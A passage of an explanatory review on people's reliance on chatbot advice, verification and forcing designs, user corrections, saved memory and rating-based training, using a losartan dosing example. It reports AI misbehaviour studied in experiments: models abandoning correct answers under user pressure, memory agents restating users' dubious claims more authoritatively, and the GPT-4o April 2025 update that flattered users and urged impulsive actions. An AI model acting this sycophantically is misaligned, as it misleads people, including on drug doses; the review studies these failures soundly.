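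Even so, these participants followed more than half of the wrong advice they asked for. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. A patient has a strong incentive to get his dose right, but no one tells him after each answer whether the chatbot was wrong.

### The loss of "I don't know"

For many medical questions, the safest conclusion a layperson can reach is "I don't know", because it leads them to ask someone who does. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, on how AI advice affects this willingness. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and participants could always decline to answer.

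The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so the model's accuracy can't justify people's reliance on it. When accuracy earned no money, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with access to it, so access reduced right answers by two thirds. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

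In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Version of the experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, payment explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
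| Advice on request, payment rule repeated with every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, payment rule repeated | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When money was at stake, people who could consult the AI did so less often and got more answers right, but they still rarely answered "I don't know." For example, when the researchers repeated the rule, payment reduced consultation from an average of 5.3 of the six questions to 4.5.

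Under this payment rule, people gain on average from answering only if they are more than 50% sure. The threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for testing models follows from the same arithmetic. When the rule was repeated and advice was available on request, people with AI answered 16% of questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, and declined the other 8%. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without AI, and would have done better to decline every question.

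The last version in the table most closely resembles a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results. People didn't have to ask for the advice, and its effect on "I don't know" answers was about as large as when they had to ask. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere, so the experiments can't show how many people tried to check and failed.

Neither study measures how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use, because Shaw and Nave made their chatbot wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions on which theirs would fail. When Marcoccia's team put the film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly.

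Shaw and Nave's results do allow a rough estimate for a better chatbot. If its advice is right for a share *a* of the puzzles, people with access to it should get

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*)

per cent of them right. That is more than the 45.8% they manage alone whenever *a* is above about 36%. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 67% right. Access would then help people on average, while most of the chatbot's errors still got past those who consulted it. The estimate assumes that people would treat a more reliable chatbot the same way, though they might well question it even less.

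### Offering or requiring a check

A designer can make checking easier by placing a button beside the answer. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this in an experiment with 477 people, using an AI health assistant that gave false information. McVerry (2026) describes the four versions in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article from Penn State University, where Sundar works. The first had a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, the second had a button for an optional check, the third had a button people had to click to continue, and the fourth had none of these.

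Each participant sent one prompt from a prepared list. One of the false replies claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the assistant more credible when it wrote more conversationally, even though its information was false. Similarly, in *The Decision to Verify*, people agreed with more wrong answers from a chatbot that used emojis and friendly phrases (*p* = 0.03), but this style made no detectable difference to how often they checked the answers.

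Nearly half of the people who had the optional button used it, a far higher rate than for clicking on sources. But they believed they were helping to test a new product, saw only one answer, and had a button designed for checking it. Someone who asks a chatbot dozens of questions a week might ignore the button.

The warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. This might mean that clicking made them more sceptical, or that sceptical people were more likely to click. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people offered the optional check click the button and rate the answer's credibility at 3, while the rest rate it at 4, for an average of 3.5. A group with no button should then average 4 if clicking lowered the ratings, but 3.5 if sceptical people were just more likely to click.

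The required button is a better test because the researchers assigned it at random and everyone in that group had to click. If the whole group rated the assistant as less credible than the group with no button did, the design would have caused the difference. But the journal paper's abstract attributes the fall in credibility to "acting on" the button, McVerry reports it for those who clicked, and neither gives an average for everyone assigned to a button. Clicking could plausibly have lowered the assistant's credibility, since the check gave people evidence about the claim, but the reported comparison doesn't establish that it did.

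All the information in this experiment was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. A button that made people doubt everything would have done as well as one that helped them tell true claims from false ones. To distinguish between these two effects, researchers would need to include correct answers and record what people did with them.

### Making people answer first or wait

A **cognitive forcing function** is a design feature that makes people think before they can use an AI's answer. The software may ask for the user's own answer first, hold back the AI's answer for a while, or show it only on request.

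*To Trust or to Think* (2021), which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists among earlier tests of such designs, reports an experiment on nutrition decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Another weakness, which Zhou and colleagues' risk cards share, is that the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

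Later results are mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several designs on people who had to find errors in plans and drafts written by AI. Only some of the differences in overreliance between the designs were statistically significant. The experiment also counted how often people doubted or corrected text that contained no errors. Any test of forced scrutiny should measure this, because people who have to look for mistakes may mark correct text as wrong.

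Answering a question before seeing advice doesn't stop people from changing their minds for the worse. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and those who then saw plain advice still failed to resist most of the wrong advice on the logic questions. No group saw the advice before answering, so we can't tell from the experiment whether answering first helped.

A more thorough approach is to hide the model's answer from people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions about which the model was unsure. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. This gap did not appear when people worked on parts of the question without seeing the model's answer. Hiding the answer might suit a hospital that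 wants its staff to review doubtful cases, but it would make little sense for a patient who came to the chatbot for an answer.

A delay alone may also do little to make users overrule wrong answers. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some people had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had as long as they liked. The time limit made people less accurate, but those without it still followed 74.6% of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 72.3% for those with it.

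A fixed delay applies to right and wrong answers alike. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and makes people wait 30 seconds for each answer, they wait five minutes for every wrong answer. If the delay then leads them to reject one in ten of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, avoiding each error takes at least 50 minutes of waiting. The wait may be worthwhile before someone changes a drug dose, but few people would put up with it for every question about side effects. A provider would have to save the delay for the riskiest questions.

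Forcing designs also assume that users can judge the matter once they stop to think. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) object to this assumption in *Vibe Visualizing*, a study of 20 people with no training in data analysis who used ChatGPT to make and interpret charts. The participants checked little, and ChatGPT had also made the charts they would have needed to check its interpretations against. The man with the tablets has a similar problem. If the chatbot asked him to enter a maximum dose before showing its own, he could only guess, and half a minute's thought would not tell him that the limit depends on his diagnosis.

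## Correcting the chatbot during the conversation

Suppose the man taking losartan opens the US label and finds a limit of 100 mg, while the chatbot still gives 150 mg. He could use the label's figure himself. But if he wants to ask the chatbot something further, such as how quickly he can raise the dose, he needs it to work from the right number, so he tells it that it is wrong. Experiments have found different results from such corrections, partly because users can make them in several ways.

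### What a correction changes

Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the whole conversation so far. A correction adds a few words to that text but does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its predictions. When the next patient asks about losartan, the model answers from the same weights, without the correction. The same happens if the man starts a new conversation, unless the product copies notes from one conversation to another. A company may later train a model on such corrections in a separate process.

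The added words can carry very different amounts of information. "Are you sure?" is a **bare challenge**, which conveys only that the user has doubts. "I think it's 100 mg" is a **proposed answer**. "The 150 mg limit is for heart failure, and I have high blood pressure" is a **reason**. The man could also paste in a **document**, such as the label's dosage paragraph.

A model may change its answer after any of these because the new text helps it find a mistake, or because agreement is a likely reply to an unhappy user. Agreeing with users whether or not they are right is called **sycophancy**. It can be hard to tell from the conversation which of the two caused the change.

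### When a bare challenge helps

The **cave rate** is the share of right answers that a chatbot abandons when challenged, and the **correction rate** is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when challenged. Research on sycophancy has mostly reported the cave rate. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both on four small open models. Each model chose one of four options, received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", wrote a reply and chose again.

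If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* the correction rate and *k* the cave rate, then challenging every answer changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The first part is the gain from corrected errors, and the second is the loss of right answers. The challenge helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*).

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model Qwen3-4B got 66% of its first answers right. When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and changed 13.6% of its right ones to wrong ones. At those rates, challenging 1,000 answers would fix about 147 of the 340 wrong ones and lose about 90 of the 660 right ones, raising accuracy by 5.7 points. If more than 76% of the first answers were right, challenges at the same rates would lower accuracy.

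A chatbot that was right 95% of the time and had the same two rates would become much less accurate if users challenged its answers. Across 1,000 answers, challenges would correct about 22 of the 50 wrong ones but make about 129 of the 950 right ones wrong, so accuracy would fall by 10.8 points.

That example is probably too pessimistic, because the cave rate tends to be lower where a model is more accurate. On easier science questions, Qwen3-4B was right 85.9% of the time and caved on only 3.6% of its right answers, while its correction rate rose to 49.6%. At those rates, challenging every answer from a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would lower its accuracy by about one percentage point.

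Stronger models may also be less likely to give up a correct answer under pressure. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, asked 18 models simple questions about ten patient records, such as which hospital service was treating the patient. They then insisted on a wrong answer with growing pressure, finally claiming that a named doctor had verified it. Most of the smaller models gave in before the end. Claude Sonnet 5 never did, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did only occasionally, when the doctor was mentioned. However, the right answer was in the record throughout, which made it easier to maintain than one recalled from training.

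*Who Flips?* (2026) challenged seven frontier models with arguments against their answers. The models differed greatly in how often they abandoned correct answers, even when their accuracy was similar. Accuracy alone is therefore not a reliable guide to how often a model will give up a correct answer when challenged.

The break-even rule also assumes that users challenge every answer. If they challenged mainly the wrong ones, a smaller share of the challenged answers would be right, and the challenges would do more good. With Qwen3-4B's exam rates and a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, users would have to be about six times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one to break even.

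Real users seem to be far less selective than that. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied logged conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which a chatbot had disputed something the user said. Users who replied pushed back 19% of the time when the chatbot was right and 24% of the time when it was wrong, based on one AI model's judgement of who was right. A second model's judgements, on a smaller sample, gave 14% and 27%. Even at those rates, if a chatbot were 95% accurate, about 91% of the answers users challenged would be right.

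Huang also had AI models play the user, and one of them pushed back more often when the chatbot was wrong (49%) than when it was right (21%). A company that tests its chatbot with simulated users could therefore overestimate how much more often real users push back on wrong answers than on right ones.

### Room to work through the answer

Reply length made a large difference in Lee's experiment. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens, roughly 70 words, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong exam answers, compared with 43.2% when it could write longer replies, and the challenge no longer improved accuracy. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the same challenge lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with short replies and raised it by 3.8 points with long ones. Reply length had much less effect on how often the models abandoned right answers. They seemed to need to write out their working to find a mistake, but not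 to give up a right answer.

A user who writes "Are you sure? Just give me the number" may therefore lose the useful part of the reply. Telling the chatbot not to change its answer without a reason does not make up for this. When Lee gave Qwen3-4B that instruction, neither rate changed measurably with short replies.

These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a laptop, and from a single wording of the challenge. The multiple-choice format also makes correction look easier than it is, because a model that drops a wrong option and picks another at random will be right one time in three. A patient asking about a dose doesn't give the model a list that contains the right answer.

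### Why another experiment found mostly harm

Tran asked questions without answer options and got a much worse result. Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. After a challenge that gave no reason, such as "I think that's wrong", it changed 71 of those correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12 of the 81 wrong ones. Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%.

The table sets this beside three of Lee's results with long replies. The rates for Tran follow from the counts above.

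| Experiment | Model | First answers right | Cave rate | Correction rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, broad exam | Qwen3-4B | 66% | 14% | 43% | 76% |
| Lee, science questions | Qwen3-4B | 86% | 4% | 50% | 93% |
| Lee, science questions | OLMo-2 7B | 77% | 13% | 37% | 74% |
| Tran, trivia without options | Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 60% | 15% | 20% |

Qwen2.5 is a generation older than Qwen3, and Tran's short-answer format probably lowered the correction rate. Short replies can't explain a cave rate of 60%, though, because none of Lee's models caved on more than 20% of right answers at any reply length. The type of question may matter more. A model can rework an exam problem and find a mistake, but longer reasoning won't supply a fact it didn't learn in training when the question is trivia or close to it, such as the maximum dose of losartan.

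A third experiment had results similar to Tran's. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pressure and corrected 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. At those rates, pressure improves accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the original answers were right. No wording was clearly the safest. "Are you sure?" did more damage to the Qwen model than an appeal to authority or emotion, while the Llama model gave in most often to emotional appeals.

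Repeating the question rarely helped either. Tran examined the 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when asked to answer again. Continuing to ask up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and asking in a fresh conversation corrected none. When allowed to abstain, the model declined to answer 94% of these questions, but it also declined 62% of the questions it had been answering correctly.

### Telling the chatbot what is wrong

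Stating the right answer worked far better, fixing between 75% and 95% of the same 81 errors, depending on the phrasing. A tentative "I think it's" followed by the answer was about as effective as a firm statement. In the opening section's worked example, users are assumed to correct 90% of the errors they find, and only this kind of correction came near that figure.

Qwen2.5-7B accepted wrong answers from users almost as often as right ones. The model corrected 57 of its 81 wrong answers (70%) when Tran simply stated the right answer, and abandoned 77 of its 119 right ones (65%) when the message stated a plausible wrong answer. At those rates, proposing an answer helps only if the user is right in at least about half of the disagreements. A layperson who disagrees with an accurate chatbot may well be right less often than that.

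Giving a chatbot a document helps if the document contains the answer. For each question, Tran gave four models a sentence retrieved from reference texts. The models corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors when the sentence contained the right answer, and 2% to 12% when it didn't. On questions the models had been answering correctly, a sentence without the answer lowered accuracy from 100% to 78% for two models, 65% for a third and 30% for the fourth. A patient asking how much losartan they can take could therefore make a good answer worse by pasting in a page about the drug that doesn't state the maximum dose.

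More capable models can find many errors when asked to look for them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted one error in each of 2,000 answers to difficult questions, for example by swapping a name or leaving out an essential step. They asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's feedback about the error.

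Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. The smaller Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%. Feedback also helped in real conversations, where the rate rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen, although the automatic scoring of those conversations agreed only weakly with human judgement. Every planted answer was wrong and the feedback pointed to a real fault, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the models would follow mistaken feedback.

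In an earlier test, *InterFeedback* (2025), GPT-4o corrected 41.9% of its errors after one round of feedback, and across the models 30% to 40% of questions remained unsolved after two rounds. For the weaker models of the time, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that a scoring model rated the reply after a complaint above the original in 74% of cases when its input included the complaint, but in only 29% when it didn't. The revision may have satisfied the user without being a better answer.

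### What makes medical models give in

Researchers have studied medical questions in the most detail. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 health questions. Each question came with a claim that a physician confirmed was plausible but false. In half of the conditions the user made the claim in the first message, and in the other half only after the model had answered correctly.

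The models gave in to 7.0% of the later challenges and 2.5% of the claims made at the start. These rates were much lower than in the trivia experiment, probably in part because the models were larger. The rate for later challenges varied widely, from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters.

How often the models gave in to a challenge depended on who the user claimed to be. When their first answer was right, they gave in to 5.1% of challenges from laypeople, 5.8% from nurses, 8.2% from medical students and 9.0% from physicians. Deferring to a doctor is often sensible, but the model can't check that the user is one, and in these cases the user was always wrong.

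Citing an invented source made the models more likely to accept a false claim in the user's first message. When the user made the false claim to challenge an earlier answer, invented sources had the opposite effect. The acceptance rate fell from 8.7% with no source to 6.6% with one and 5.7% with several. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception and accepted the false claim more often in these challenges when the user cited a single source.

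The written reasoning of two of the models suggests why. After a challenge, they gave in about 77% of the time when more than 40% of their reasoning sentences re-examined their earlier answer, but less than 2% of the time when few did. When the user cited invented sources, about 24% of the models' reasoning dealt with the user's claim and evidence if these came as a challenge, compared with 18% if they came in the first message. This may have helped the models notice implausible sources. A user who only asks "Are you sure?" gives the model nothing to examine except its own answer. These are only associations, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

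Putting the verified answer in the models' instructions reduced how often they gave in to a challenge only slightly, from 7.8% to 6.3%. The type of question mattered more. Across all conditions, the models gave in to 16.6% of false claims about how common a disease is or who is at risk of it, compared with 3.3% of those about treatment. Ping and colleagues challenged only right answers, so they did not measure how often a challenge corrects a wrong one.

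In *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report far higher figures for models that interpret medical images. They gave 24 models 2,122 images with multiple-choice questions about the diagnosis, along with a wrong suggestion from a supposed patient, medical student or physician. GPT-4.1 chose the suggested answer 59% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Two of the four models built for medicine did so more than 97% of the time.

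Those rates overstate the danger somewhat. The researchers kept only suggestions that had misled models in trials, and they counted cases where a model would have picked the same wrong option anyway. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. It is still worrying that the models followed wrong suggestions most in the specialties where they were least accurate.

*EchoBench* also tested whether models would correct their own wrong answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash corrected 96% when the prompt supplied the right answer and 51% when it did not. GPT-4.1 corrected only 17% with the right answer supplied, but 40% without it. This is hard to reconcile with how readily it accepted wrong suggestions, and the wording of the prompts may be partly responsible. When the prompt did not supply the answer, many of the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

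### Making a model firmer

A developer could try to train or adjust a model to stop giving in, but it may then stop accepting valid corrections too. Lee altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B to make it keep its answers. When the model could not reason before answering, its cave rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but its correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Overall accuracy did not change. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) gives the same warning and distinguishes giving in to a user who offers nothing new from revising an answer in response to evidence.

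Tripathi and colleagues had more success by intervening only when software detected a false claim or pressure in the user's message. In 600 series of challenges, their adjusted version of MedGemma, a small medical model, held out longer than the original in 551 and gave in sooner in 12. They then planted a wrong answer in 100 conversations and asked the model to recheck the patient's record. It wrongly rejected the information in the record in only two, and a second adjusted model never did. Both models could resist pressure and still accept a correction, probably because they had a record to consult, which a chatbot answering from memory does not.

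### Apologies that change nothing

The tone of a reply is a poor guide to whether the answer has changed. Lee found that when OLMo-2 was challenged on questions it had first answered correctly, it opened with a phrase such as "You're right" or "I apologize" and then kept its answer on 80% to 87% of them. It abandoned its answer on nearly all the rest, so it rarely kept a correct answer without first using such a phrase. The Qwen models almost never opened this way and then kept their answer.

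A patient who reads only the first line could think that the chatbot had withdrawn a correct dose. If the first answer was wrong, he might assume that the chatbot had fixed it and mistake the same figure for a corrected one, so he has to compare the numbers.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases of the opposite mismatch, in which a model's written reasoning still reaches the right answer but its reply gives in to the user. Users might notice this if they could read the reasoning, but they often can't.

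### When the chatbot admits the mistake

The chatbot can also correct itself, and users judge it by how it handles the mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, participants received a correction from Drew, from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page, depending on their group.

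Belief in the false statement fell by 2.8 points on a seven-point scale when Drew gave the correction, 3.0 when Dr. Kerry did and 2.6 when the web page did. The differences between these drops could be due to chance, though with 40 people assigned to each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Trust in Drew differed more clearly, averaging 5.6 out of 7 among people who saw Drew correct itself and 4.8 in each of the other groups.

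Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repairs an error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. But they measured trust only at the end, so the experiment can't show whether trust stayed at its earlier level or fell less than it would have without self-correction. It's also unclear whether the extra trust is a good thing. One participant reported trusting Drew's statements more after learning that it could correct misinformation, but a scripted correction is no evidence that the chatbot would catch its next mistake.

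The participants also took the correction as a sign of honesty. If people react the same way when a chatbot gives in to a challenge, the chatbot could gain credibility by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. The experiment couldn't test this because every correction was accurate.

In *Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, Omodara (2025) had 52 people use a banking chatbot for tasks such as checking a balance or transferring money. In the first phase, the chatbot was designed to make errors. When a participant reported one, it responded with an apology, a practical remedy or an explanation. Participants then used a version that made no errors.

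Participants rated the explanation as the most effective repair, at 4.92 on average, compared with 4.56 for the remedy and 4.15 for the apology (*p* = 0.008). Their final trust in the chatbot did not differ significantly between the three repairs (*p* = 0.105). Every group received a repair and used the error-free version before the final rating, so better service may explain much of the recovery in trust. An explanation could still be more useful for oversight than an apology, because a customer who learns that the chatbot read the wrong account has a reason to recheck its other answers about that account.

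### What the user has to supply

The type of correction with the best evidence behind it identifies the error, gives the right answer with a passage that supports it, and lets the model compare the two answers. A user must already know the right answer to write one. The man with the tablets asked the chatbot because he didn't know the maximum dose, so he couldn't have written such a correction.

As chatbots improve, the remaining errors may also become harder for users to correct. *ChatBench* (2025) found that when a conversation ended with a wrong answer from the chatbot, users were much more likely to still reach the right answer if the chatbot was the small Llama-3.1-8B than if it was GPT-4o.

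A genuine document can also mislead a chatbot. If the chatbot had correctly answered 100 mg, the man might have pasted in the British paragraph on heart failure and asked the chatbot to correct itself. These experiments used invented sources or sentences that lacked the answer, so they don't show how often a model would detect that a genuine passage applies to a different patient.

Asking another chatbot to choose between the old and new versions is not reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs of revised answers from real conversations. In each pair, only the answer written with the user's feedback had addressed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that answer in 34% of the pairs written by Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those written by Qwen3-8B.

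The man does know one relevant fact that the chatbot lacks, his diagnosis. He could write, "I take it for high blood pressure, not heart failure. What is the maximum for that?" This requires no knowledge of pharmacology and doesn't push the model towards a particular number. None of these experiments tested such a message, but it supplies the fact on which the right answer depends. If the figure then changes from 150 mg to 100 mg, he still has to find out which is right, and a pharmacist can tell him.

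## What happens to a correction after the conversation

Even if the man taking losartan gets the chatbot to correct its answer to 100 mg, the next patient who asks may still get 150 mg. In Pyae's survey, 74% of frequent users were comfortable telling a chatbot it was wrong, and some wrote that it should avoid repeating the mistake. Some users assume chatbots already remember earlier conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who referred to conversations the model could not see, including one who wrote, "no, i gave you the script already".

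### Four routes

A correction can outlast the conversation by four routes, which differ in who sees it, how soon it acts and whom it protects.

| Route | Who sees the correction | When it takes effect | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's saved memory | The user, if the product displays its notes | In the user's next conversation | That user |
| An edit to the documents the chatbot retrieves | The staff who maintain the documents | Once the search system includes the new text | Everyone whose question brings up that text |
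| Review by the deployer's staff | The reviewers | Once they have checked it and changed something | All the deployer's users |
| Later training of the model | Mostly software at the provider | With a later version of the model | Possibly every user, but with no guarantee for any one fact |

The routes can overlap, since a reviewer who accepts a correction will often edit a document. Training is usually the slowest route. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every two to three months.

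### Saved memory

*PersistBench* (2026) describes a chatbot's memory as a set of short statements about the user. Software extracts them during the conversation, as in ChatGPT, or at the end of it, as in Claude. Many products then put all the statements into the prompt of every new conversation.

The wording of the note affects the chatbot's later answers. "Takes losartan for high blood pressure" would help it choose the right dose limit from then on. "The maximum dose of losartan is 100 mg" would be right for this man, but it could mislead the chatbot if he later asked about the dose for his mother, who has heart failure.

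Some systems discard factual corrections by design. The assistant in *DoubleAgents* (2025) turns users' edits into notes, but its instructions for emails limit the model to learning from changes to format and style, not changes to content such as dates. By contrast, the academic search tool in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) stores the user's wording with the supporting source and has the model repeat that wording exactly whenever it rewrites the text, which would preserve wrong corrections as reliably as right ones.

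Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested what happens when the user is wrong, using 16 models in two agent programs that write their own notes. In the first chat, the user made a questionable claim, such as that throwing away belongings is never correct. The researchers then asked three neutral questions in a new chat, where the agent had only its notes. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the agent's note stated the claim with more authority than the user had.

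The agents chose what to save, so part of that gap may come from claims the models would have favoured anyway. Most of the claims also concerned preferences and social judgements rather than facts such as doses. Newer models relied on the claim much less often. In one of the programs, GPT-5.5 did so in 71% of runs and GPT-6-Sol in 15%. However, saving a claim still more than doubled the rate for the newer generations.

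A user who finds a false note should edit or delete it rather than argue with the chatbot. When Mao and colleagues tried both with the model MiniMax-M3, editing the note worked better, lowering the rate from 36.3% to 30.3% in one program and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other. These drops look small partly because the model saved the claim in only about 23% of runs, so the other runs had no note to edit.

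Researchers know less about facts that change several times. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) notes that two earlier memory tests covered updates across no more than two or three sessions. A patient's dose could easily change more times than that over several years.

### Edits to the documents

If a hospital's chatbot draws on the hospital's own leaflets, staff can correct its answers for all users by editing the leaflet. They can also store the correction as a separate entry. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which software finds stored updates relevant to a question and places them above the question in the prompt, under the label "Updated Information".

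The search may bring up an update that doesn't apply, such as the limit for high blood pressure when the patient has heart failure. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) includes up to three unneeded updates in each training example so that the model learns to use only the relevant ones.

Adding a correction may not be enough if copies of the old answer crowd it out of the search results. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, using four systems that store an agent's past work. For each of 190 questions, they planted an old answer. In one condition, the software retrieved it six times and stored a new version each time. The researchers then added a verified correction, but the share of search results taken up by versions of the old answer barely fell over the next 30 queries.

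The team's remedy treats all versions from one source as a single piece of evidence and excludes versions that a verified correction has replaced. The old versions stay in storage, where staff can still inspect them. The team also instructs the model to prefer verified facts. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. The correction was always the right answer in this comparison, so the gain comes from following corrections that somebody has already checked.

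A hospital's document library could have the same problem. If the wrong dose appears in a leaflet, a list of common questions and three archived replies, staff who correct only the leaflet leave four wrong copies that a search can still find.

### How ratings become a training signal

Many chatbots let users react to an answer with a thumb or a heart, which takes much less effort than writing a correction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used hearts to train its chatbot, and thumbs can be used the same way.

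Meta's researchers first labelled each answer by whether the user had given it a heart. They then used a million examples to train a **reward model**, a smaller language model that predicts how likely an answer is to get a heart. Finally, the main model wrote four answers to each prompt, software picked the one with the best score, and the researchers trained the main model to write more answers like it. Other parts of the training used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which the researchers trained on paid annotators' judgements.

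Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and these clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. An answer without a heart counted as a negative example, so a correct dose that a patient followed without giving a heart would have had the same label as a wrong one.

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and associated with satisfaction. Accuracy was not one of their reasons. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later.

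People also rarely reward refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped. In medicine this bias could be dangerous, because "I can't advise going above 100 mg, please ask your doctor" may be the best available answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found a similar bias in what users write. Praise was rare, and some of it was for complying with improper requests.

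In a live test, a model trained with a small weight on heart reactions received 9.7% more of them than the standard model, and one with a larger weight received 28% more. If the starting rate was about 1 in 1,000 messages, a 28% increase would raise it to only about 1.3 in 1,000. But the model's tone became more positive and bubbly for everyone, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the researchers gave hearts too much weight, the model began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

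### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious failure with ratings in ChatGPT. It released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The new model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

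In OpenAI's tests before release, the model generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said that decision was wrong.

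The trial with users was poorly suited to detecting that the model agreed too much. Such trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped train the model. If people reward agreement, a model that agrees too much will do well in both training and the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback may have helped cause the problem and also helped staff notice it.

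OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try models early, and announce the known limitations of each update. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction as well, though this still doesn't measure accuracy.

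The accounts include no figures on how much more sycophantic the model became, and OpenAI doesn't report retraining it without the ratings. The case is good evidence that a provider can release a model whose faults its users like, but weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

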